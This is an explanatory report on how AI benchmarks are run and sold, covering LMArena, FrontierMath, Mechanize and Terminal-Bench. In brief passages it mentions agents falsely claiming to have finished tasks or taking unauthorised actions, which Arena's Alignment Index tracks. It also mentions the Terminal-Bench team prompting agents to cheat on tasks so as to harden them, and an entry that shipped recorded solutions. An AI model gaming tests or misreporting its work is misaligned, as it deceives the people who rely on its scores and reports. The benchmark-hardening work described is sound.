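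LMArena launched its paid product in September 2025. Unlike a software task, a vote has no definite solution to sell, but Arena found buyers for access to its voters. LMArena's *New Product* offers AI laboratories, other businesses and software developers a detailed analysis of how the site's visitors judge their models. Customers also get guaranteed delivery dates and samples of the feedback, so they can check the analysis. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says the price depends on how many battles, votes and prompts a customer uses. *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (Bort, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Arena's partners.

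So Arena ranks the companies that pay it. It has promised to judge all models by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and to keep the leaderboard free. The voters aren't paid, though they get free use of the models. Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months* (June 2026) reports 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and more than 10 million visitors a month.

By late 2026 Arena had separate leaderboards for text, web development, search, documents, images and video. Since June it has also ranked agents, partly by signs of success or failure, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to correct the agent. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. Language models now do some of the grading on these newer boards, such as judging whether a failed command was the agent's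 mistake.

In September 2025 Scale AI, the data vendor that made SWE-bench Pro, launched a rival to Arena called SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard based on votes from unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) explains that, like Arena's voters, these contributors get free access to leading models in return.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

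Arena's neutrality came into question in April 2025, the same month it became a company. Meta released its Llama 4 models that month, and Llama 4 Maverick appeared second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed that the entry reflected the public release, then noticed that the public model lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

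Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, in which the experimental version tended to write longer and more engaging answers. In an extreme example from Surge AI, the model responded to a question about what time it was with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but no straight answer.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version to the site and said it would update its policies.

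Nothing suggests that the votes were false, and people apparently did prefer the experimental version's answers. The second-place ranking misled because readers took it as a result for the model that developers could download, which was a different one.

### Private tests and unequal data

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader criticism. It combined several sets of records covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of their frustration that one of Cohere's models had seemed to appear in too few battles. The NeurIPS conference later accepted the paper.

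To find unreleased models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, along with models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Arena's board for image understanding had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. The small developer Reka had one, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. A developer could see the private scores and publish only the version it liked best.

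Private variants also bring in data. When a visitor sends a prompt to a model that runs on its developer's own servers, the developer receives the prompt. Singh and colleagues used each developer's share of battles to estimate its share of this data:

- OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%.
- All 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.
- All 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

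Some models also appeared far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3%. Developers whose models ran on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from their models' battles.

The researchers tested whether such data helps by training three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy had the same amount of training, but examples from Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

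| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, so the training seems to have taught the model to answer this kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable. Visitors also repeat one another's prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a developer with one month's prompts already has a small part of the next month's.

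The researchers also questioned how Arena retires models. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles. This matters if visitors' questions change, because a retired model's rating is based on the old ones. In a simulation with four models and a gradual shift from one type of task to another, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

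### The best of 27

The most heated dispute is over how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. A rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it is partly due to chance. The standard error measures how large this chance error typically is. If a developer tests several equally good variants, their ratings will still differ, and the highest rating will usually overstate how good that variant is.

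The expected inflation is the standard error times the average highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), where N is the number of variants. That average is about 1.5 for 10 variants and about 2 for 27.

A model's win rate against an equally strong opponent has a standard error of 0.5/√n after n votes, or about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 votes. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000.

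| Equally good variants tested | Inflation in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. The table ignores ties, which make ratings a little less noisy.

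Singh and colleagues estimated a much larger gain. In its reply, Arena disputes their simulated gain of more than 100 points. The body of their paper now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still lists about 100 for ten. Luck alone can't easily produce even 50 points. The expected maximum of 20 draws is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, several times the standard error after 3,000 votes.

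Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from an assumption that some variants really are better than others. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena team objects that the researchers chose the spread in ability arbitrarily, and that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose. According to The Decoder, the researchers answer that versions of a model often differ in ability, so treating them as identical is unrealistic.

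Cohere tried this on the live site. It entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and they received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap. Each extended about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is well within chance. But the developer could still have published the higher-rated copy and finished several places higher. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

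Arena also points out that inflation from lucky early votes shrinks as new votes come in. If a variant's first 3,000 votes inflate its rating by 13 points, another 3,000 votes after release reduce the inflation to about half that. This is a good defence of the long-run rankings, but a weaker defence of launch-day rankings, which are the ones developers announce.

So the two sides disagree more about fairness than about statistics. When the variants differ, the winner's rating may be accurate, because visitors do prefer that variant. But a developer who tests 27 variants is more likely to find one that suits Arena's voters than an equally skilled developer who tests one.

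### The rest of Arena's reply

Arena and the researchers disagree about the share of open models mostly because they define "open" differently. Arena objected to the researchers' figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%. The lower figure counts only fully open-source models, whose training data or code is public along with their weights. Adding the researchers' figure for open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

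Arena also rejected the charge that private testing rested on an "unstated policy", since it had published rules in March 2024. Those rules, as quoted in Willison (2024), did allow developers to "test their unreleased models anonymously". But Arena promised to state explicitly that a developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording was unclear on this point.

Whether Arena favoured the large laboratories is disputed. Arena says that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories enter more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four from Cohere on the main board and say that they entered these for the study. They complain that smaller developers didn't know they could enter so many variants. Neither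 side has published evidence of what Arena told each developer, so this remains unresolved.

Arena says it shows leading models more often to give visitors better answers, and that its rating calculation corrects for the difference. That correction protects the ratings, but the developers of those models still receive more data than others.

The training experiment is also still in dispute. Arena notes that a language model, not human voters, judged the answers. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, which means it orders existing models in nearly the same way as human voters do. But a model trained to do well on such prompts might not gain as much with people, so the 112% can't be read as a gain on the live leaderboard.

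### What changed, and what laboratories still receive

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules as of April 2026, several of which address complaints from the year before. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and marks a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release.

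Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to cap the number that a developer can test at once, for example at three. Arena has done neither. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them, whereas nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. A rating can also appear after as few as 1,000 votes, when luck affects it most.

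Under the rules, Arena also shares conversations from the tests of unreleased models with their developers, to help them improve the models. A private test therefore gives the developer training material as well as a score, and testing more variants provides more material. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

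## FrontierMath and Mechanize: from an independent evaluator to a seller of environments

The research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Epoch kept the benchmark, whereas Chatbot Arena's makers turned theirs into a company. In 2025, three of FrontierMath's authors left Epoch to found Mechanize, which sells RL environments. They had already made tasks for an AI laboratory while at Epoch, since OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath and owns the problems it paid for.

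### Answers that a program can check

When FrontierMath came out, the leading models scored above 90% on older mathematics tests. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that more than 60 mathematicians helped to make the test, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. One published sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve a problem.

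The grader checks only the final answer, so a model could score by luck. To limit this, the authors wanted the problems to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. Answers tend to be long numbers or complicated objects. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguity and shortcuts. When Epoch had a random sample reviewed again, about one problem in 20 contained an error.

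According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model taking the test can think at length and run Python code. It submits its answer as a short Python function, which the grader runs for up to 30 seconds. A correct result earns one point and anything else earns zero. The score doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a model that reaches the right answer by relying on a pattern without proving it gets the same point as one that proves the pattern holds.

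The first 300 problems came in three tiers. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Tier 1 is close to olympiad and hard undergraduate problems, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory research done early in a doctorate. Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 problems, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these by doing a few weeks of research in their own field and condensing each result into one checkable question.

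None of the six models that Epoch tested in 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, called the research-level ones "extremely challenging".

### Who paid, and who knew

The original announcement didn't mention OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained the arrangement. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which it owns, and received the questions and solutions. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

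Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and got an answer only shortly before 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with a record FrontierMath score. Epoch then named OpenAI as a partner but didn't say who owned the problems or who could see them. In the meantime, journalists had reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

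In January 2025 contributors and other critics objected on public forums. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that an AI company was funding the benchmark. Epoch says the contract did not stop it from telling them, which makes this failure Epoch's rather than OpenAI's. Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the institute should have been more open. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes his promise of "clearer information about funding sources, data access, and usage purposes" in future projects.

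Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One contributor replied that outsiders had no way to check this, and that people often train on test data without noticing. A laboratory can also benefit from a private set of hard problems without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

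Epoch's remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. The set was still unfinished in January, a month after the o3 announcement. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's reported score but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on that set.

OpenAI and xAI have both paid Epoch. xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. In that case, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over what it published.

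### Two scores for o3

At the December presentation, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model use a lot of computing power on each problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that on 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own result for the newly released model, about 10%.

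| | OpenAI's test | Epoch's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Unreleased version | Public version |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch's own |

Epoch took no part in OpenAI's test. It suggests that OpenAI may have scored higher because it had a stronger harness, more computing power or an easier selection of problems. The selection can't explain the whole difference. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If those 180 are all among the 290, the same 45 solutions would give at least 15.5% on the larger set.

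Computing power probably matters more. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's, but Chen had quoted the higher one. The model had also changed. According to Dataconomy, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on its own benchmark, said the public o3 was tuned for use in products and came in versions that used less computing power.

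Extra attempts can greatly raise a model's score without any change to its weights. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5, a later model, solved 29% of the problems in one run, 39% at least once in four runs, and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The last two figures overstate how well the model would do on a real test, which accepts one answer, because it would have to know which of its attempts to submit.

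So the gap can be explained without assuming that o3 had trained on the answers. It doesn't rule that out either. The held-out problems are a better check, and Epoch has used them on later OpenAI models. If a model had memorised solutions, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give these results:

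| Model and tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4 the models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, perhaps because those are easier. Only Tiers 1–3 show the pattern that memorisation would produce. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But Epoch holds back the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so the difference between the two groups there has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. The check would catch wholesale memorisation, but a real advantage of 10 points could easily go undetected.

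### From 2% to saturation

The best results then climbed as follows. All the figures are Epoch's except the last, which comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Version of the benchmark | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of six models, 2024 | Original | Under 2% | – |
| o3 | Original | About 10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 50% | 38% |
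| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | – | 97.6% |

Part of the increase in scores from GPT-5.4 Pro to Claude Fable 5 came from fixing errors in the test. QbitAI reports that OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while running FrontierMath. Epoch had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, then asked mathematicians to review them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. That was 42% of the original 350, compared with Epoch's 2024 estimate of one in 20. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed similar.

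The errors also cast doubt on Epoch's earlier estimate that less than 70% of the problems were within reach of 2025 models, since some of the problems that seemed out of reach presumably had a wrong answer in the key. As with SWE-bench Verified, people found many of the faults only once models were good enough to give correct answers that the grader marked wrong.

When Tier 4 launched, the best score was about 5%. Models had solved only three of its problems across all their attempts, each time by relying on a correct assumption that they hadn't properly justified. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts,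 whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

Epoch's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), drops the secret answer key. It consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model has to settle it and write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With $300 of computing per problem, Astra solved 3% of the conjectures.

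### Three authors start a company

Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the FrontierMath paper, announced Mechanize in April 2025, three months after the funding dispute. Mechanize describes its products as "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data", and its goal as "the full automation of the economy". The environments are meant to cover what people do in ordinary jobs: using a computer, coordinating with colleagues, changing priorities after an interruption, and finishing long tasks that have no clear test of success. The founders expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating this kind of work rather than from what they call "geniuses in a data center".

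Friedman, who had paid for FrontierMath's pilot, was among the first investors in Mechanize. In September 2025, TechCrunch cited two unnamed people as saying that Mechanize was already working with Anthropic. The report doesn't show what Anthropic bought or how it used the purchase.

Mechanize began with software engineering. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, by the company's founders, explains that language models first train on books, articles and forum posts that already exist, whereas people have to build each reinforcement learning task and its grader. The founders propose "replication training", in which a model has to duplicate an existing program or one of its features, starting with simple command-line tools.

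The method is appealing because there are a great many programs to copy, and each copy can be graded against the original program's output, as in ProgramBench, the later benchmark from SWE-bench's John Yang and colleagues. But a model may have seen the original's source code, and copying a program whose behaviour is fixed gives little practice in deciding what a program should do, which is a large part of an engineer's job.

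Epoch and METR released a benchmark of the same form, MirrorCode, in 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes its 25 target programs, which range from Unix utilities to cryptography, and reports a best score of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch says that model rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same without AI. Epoch and its former staff may have arrived at the idea independently, since a finished program is an obvious standard for grading a copy automatically. But a laboratory that trained a model on Mechanize's replication tasks would also be preparing it for Epoch's test, whether or not anyone intended it.

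### Why Mechanize thinks tasks should be expensive

A company that hand-builds tasks has to explain why laboratories shouldn't buy thousands of cheap ones. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, answer that the price of a task is small beside the cost of the computing power spent on it. They forecast that cost for about August 2026:

1. An attempt at a task would produce about 500,000 tokens, up from 100,000 in August 2025.
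2. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output, one attempt costs $7.50.
3. A training run makes 64 attempts at each task, which costs $480.
4. A laboratory uses each task in about five runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

The same calculation with 100,000 tokens gives $480, close to the $500 they considered a sensible minimum price for a task in 2025. They argue that data and computing power complement each other, so a laboratory that spends $2,400 on running a task and only $100 on the task itself saves little and risks a poor training run. They compare this to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They expected laboratories to pay a few thousand dollars per task within a year, and to prefer full-time experts to automatic generation and low-paid contractors.

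The total depends heavily on step 2. A laboratory's own cost is lower than its list price, and the list price is the right measure only if the laboratory could otherwise have sold all that capacity. One participant in an online debate estimated that an attempt costs between 10 cents and $1, which would make the total $32 to $320. The same calculation gives $8,000 at the $50 per million output tokens that OpenAI now charges for GPT-6 Astra.

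Even if the $2,400 estimate is right, the founders conclude too much from it. It shows that a bad task is costly, but not that an expensive task is good or that a cheap one is bad. The Qwen team made about 800,000 repair tasks automatically. At $2,400 each, training on all of them would use $1.9 billion of computing power, so the estimate can apply only to a much smaller number of long, difficult tasks. Writing in Epoch's newsletter some months after the forecast, Barber and Denain reported hearing that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. They also cited the $2,400 estimate as a reason why cheap tasks might be wasteful. Epoch's newsletter thus passed on an estimate from a company that sells expensive tasks and whose founders had left Epoch.

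### The dispute over its founding

Critics worried about this kind of use before Mechanize existed. During the funding dispute, one argued that mathematicians should be told if their work on a benchmark might help make models more capable, so they could decide whether to take part. Some contributors may have seen FrontierMath as a way to monitor AI.

Mechanize gave people a specific reason for that worry. Epoch was known as a neutral source of figures on AI progress, and people who were anxious about that progress relied on it. One of its co-founders was now using what he had learned there to speed up that progress. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, took the company's announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on AI capabilities.

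Mechanize's founders don't deny that they want to speed up automation. Besiroglu replied that it would bring great abundance and higher living standards, and that people could still prosper from other income if wages fell. The three have also argued that full automation will come regardless of who builds it. These arguments defend the goal, but they don't address the complaint of a contributor who disagrees with it and didn't know about it when helping them. An Epoch employee, speaking personally, replied that the institute had never made safety its explicit mission, partly because doing so might have made its research look less neutral. Epoch says on its website that Besiroglu left to co-lead Mechanize and remains a research adviser to Epoch.

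The careers, the adviser's role and the products are documented. There is no public evidence that Mechanize sold any FrontierMath problem, and it had no right to sell the 300 problems that OpenAI owns. There is also no evidence that the founders planned the company while they were making the benchmark.

It is reasonable to infer that making FrontierMath helped Mechanize, even if the company received none of the problems. To make the benchmark, Epoch had to recruit experts, get them to write tasks that current models nearly always failed, build graders that were hard to fool, and deliver the results to a paying laboratory. An environment company does much the same work. Through FrontierMath, its makers also met a likely customer and became known to other laboratories.

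The mathematics probably mattered less, since Mechanize started with software. The 2026 audit suggests that the makers' quality control was weaker than it looked when they left. An error in the answer key only lowers a benchmark score, but in training it can cause every correct attempt to be marked wrong. By Mechanize's own figures, a laboratory would spend $480 per run on such a task, and the model would learn nothing from it or learn to prefer the wrong answer.

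## Terminal-Bench: a benchmark whose format became a tool for making training tasks

Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can do a job on a computer by typing commands. Stanford University and the Laude Institute, which funds research and helps turn it into products, released it in May 2025. Its creators also published Harbor, a free program for running the benchmark, and other software can now train a model directly on any task written in Harbor's format. The creators don't appear to have founded a company, unlike the FrontierMath creators who started Mechanize.

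### From bug reports to any job on a computer

Terminal-Bench's format is a simplified version of SWE-bench's. In Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team*, Alex Shaw of the Laude Institute recalls spending three months on the K Prize, a $1 million contest built around a continually updated SWE-bench. Every SWE-bench task depends on a GitHub bug report and the tests that came with the fix. Shaw saw that a more general task needs only an instruction, a container and a script that tests the result. Because a container is in effect a simulated computer, such tasks can cover almost anything a person can do on a computer.

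Mike Merrill, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Merrill's supervisor Ludwig Schmidt were interested for a different reason. Most attempts to have language models operate a computer required the models to look at the screen and move a cursor, which they did badly. A terminal, the window in which a user types commands, works entirely in text.

Laude's founder, Andy Konwinski, told the team to talk to users before writing more tasks. Agent developers said they didn't need more tasks but wanted a way to test their existing agents with all their usual tools. The team therefore installs the whole agent inside the container. One drawback is that the container needs an internet connection to reach the agent's language model. The team also had no reliable way to count the steps of an arbitrary agent, so it gave each task a time limit, which means a slow connection can lower a score.

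The first release had 80 tasks. Merrill recruited people to write them by calling students who had emailed Schmidt about research work and offering co-authorship to anyone who made three tasks.

### One task, file by file

One task in version 2.0, which Vals AI uses as its example, is to train a fastText model, a small program that sorts text into categories. In Harbor's format, which Meridian Labs' *Task Format* sets out, such a task is a folder with five parts:

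- `instruction.md` holds the request that the agent reads.
- `task.toml` holds settings such as the time limit and the container's memory.
- `environment/` holds the recipe for building the container.
- `solution/` holds a script that solves the task.
- `tests/` holds the script that grades the attempt.

The agent types a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. Here it might look through the training data, train a first model, find that it makes too many mistakes, and try again with other settings. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the test script checks what the agent has left behind and writes a number to a file, usually 1 for success or 0 for failure.

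The solution script checks the task. If running it doesn't make every test pass, the task or its tests are faulty. Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task* notes that public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench require this script, so anyone who downloads the tasks also gets the answers.

### Two rounds of repairs

Some of the original tasks were unfair, and others were pointless. One required the agent to download a YouTube video, but the site kept changing its defences against automated programs, so a solution could work one day and fail the next (Merrill and Shaw, 2025, *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*). In tasks that involved training a model, random variation could push a good attempt below an arbitrary pass mark. Every strong model passed the "Hello World" exercise, which was meant for debugging.

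For version 2.0, released in November 2025, Merrill and Shaw reviewed every task by hand with a checklist and ran many agents on each one. They removed the YouTube and "Hello World" tasks, tightened vague specifications and made the set harder. They had hoped for 100 tasks, but only 89 met their standard. Merrill was confident that every task was now possible and that a perfect agent could score close to 100%.

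That confidence was only partly justified. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 with automated checks and a judging model, and found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%). Their fixes became version 2.1 in May 2026. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, but the agents' ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The defects had therefore made it misleading to compare any score with 100%, but had little effect on comparisons between agents.

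### How fast scores rose

While the team was developing version 2.0, models scored about 20 to 30%. According to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #1* (2026), another interview with Shaw, the better ones reached 40 to 45% by the release in November. By March 2026, OpenAI's entries scored around 75%, and harnesses built specially for the benchmark had reached 80%. Each of the 89 tasks had been solved by at least one agent. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives a median score of 44% for the 142 published entries.

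| Version | Released | Tasks | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | – |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | About 80% by March 2026 |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 91.9% in June 2026 |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 34.4% at release, 42.7% later |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 67.2% in November 2026 |

The 91.9% comes from OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that uses several agents at once. Results on version 2.1 depend heavily on the harness. R&D World (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% in OpenAI's test and about 81% when Anthropic ran it in a simpler harness. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from OpenAI's harness, Codex, to the benchmark team's own, Terminus 2, could lower its score by as much as 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the budget for each task, so Terminus 2 was slower rather than less capable. Later models still do well in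 Terminus 2, where Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% as of October.

The top scores were bunched near the maximum, so the Terminal-Bench team wrote new tasks for version 3.0 that were longer and more varied, including computer-aided design, music scores and formal proofs. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. The team also told an agent to try to cheat on each proposed task, and moved grading to a separate container that the agent being tested never enters.

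Version 4.0 followed a month later. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, two of them because solutions had become public and two because all the latest models solved them every time. It repaired 19 others and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. Since then, the version number has shown whether old results are still valid. If the first digit changes, users must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work, and if the third changes, the results remain valid.

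The best score has since risen from 42.7% on version 3.0 to 67.2% on version 4.0, which Kimi K3.1 Pro achieved in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Part of that increase comes from changes to the test. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Claude Opus 5 at 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on version 4.0. Most of the remaining 13 points probably reflect better models, since both models were given the same tasks on version 4.0.

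### Shaw's account of hill-climbing

In March 2026 Shaw was surprised by how quickly laboratories had raised their scores on version 2.0, and found the result "a little bit confusing". Shaw considered the benchmark relatively hard to cheat, and so believed that models had really improved at the kinds of tasks it contains. But Shaw used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, every day and had expected much better from a score of 80%. The agent still added needless complexity, struggled to build on its own earlier work and wrote code that was neither robust nor secure.

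Shaw's explanation is that programming is too broad for 89 tasks to cover, and he says the field needs a thousand times more benchmarks. The test scripts may also be part of the reason. They check the result of one job, so a model isn't penalized for leaving code that the next programmer can't work with. METR's maintainers rejected many SWE-bench patches for similar reasons. Shaw's impression comes from one person's use of models that are now most of a year old. But the benchmark doesn't measure the faults he describes, so higher scores since then don't show that those faults have gone away.

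Cheating by the agent's developer is harder to rule out. All entries are public, and a contributor once caught an entrant whose agent included recorded solutions to the tasks. But an entry would not show whether a laboratory had fine-tuned its model on the published solutions. The benchmark's website includes a canary string, which keeps the benchmark out of training data only if laboratories filter for it.

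New tasks provide a partial check for memorisation, because a model that relied on memorised solutions should fall behind its rivals when the tasks change. The team published results for six models on versions 2.1 and 3.0, and none clearly fell behind. Grok 4.5 dropped from second place to fourth, but it had led the models that overtook it by less than a point. The comparison would miss memorisation if every laboratory had trained on the solutions to the same extent. Shaw's answer is to keep making new benchmarks quickly, with a "benchmark factory".

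### Harbor: the same folder for tests and training

Merrill and Shaw released Harbor alongside version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, after people had used the benchmark in ways the two hadn't planned. Some companies wrote private tasks in its format and ran them as a check before each new release of their agent. One developer used synthetic tasks in the format to train a Qwen model with reinforcement learning. GEPA is a tool that improves the wording of prompts, and its developers used Terminal-Bench to score their attempts. Shaw realised that all of these uses required running an agent in a container many times and recording each attempt with a score, which is what Harbor does.

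The original software made this slow. To run tasks in parallel, a user had to rent one very large machine, which might fit 32 containers. Harbor can spread the work over thousands of containers rented from cloud companies. The difference matters much more for training than for testing. Suppose a laboratory makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and each attempt takes 15 minutes. The 64,000 attempts would take 500 hours, or about three weeks, with 32 containers, but eight hours with 2,000. A lead developer of SkyRL, a training program from Berkeley, told Shaw that running containers at scale was often the hardest part for new users, harder than updating the model's weights.

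The tasks don't depend on Harbor itself. Harbor's documentation compares them to software packages that any compatible program can use. One such program is TRL, a library for training language models. As Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes it, training on a folder of Harbor tasks works like this:

1. For each attempt, TRL starts a fresh container and gives the model the text of the instruction.
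2. The model's commands run inside the container.
3. When the attempt ends, TRL runs the task's own grader once.
4. TRL reads the number that the grader produces and uses it as the reward.

Training differs from testing only in the last step, so a laboratory that has a test task in this format can also train on it without rewriting it.

The saving grows with the number of tasks and programs. Harbor has adapters that convert 54 existing benchmarks to its format. Without a common format, a laboratory that wanted to use all of them in five programs for testing and training would need 270 separate connections. A common format reduces that number to 59 (54 to convert the benchmarks and five to read the result). Vendors presumably benefit too, because they can build a task once and offer it to any customer whose software reads the format.

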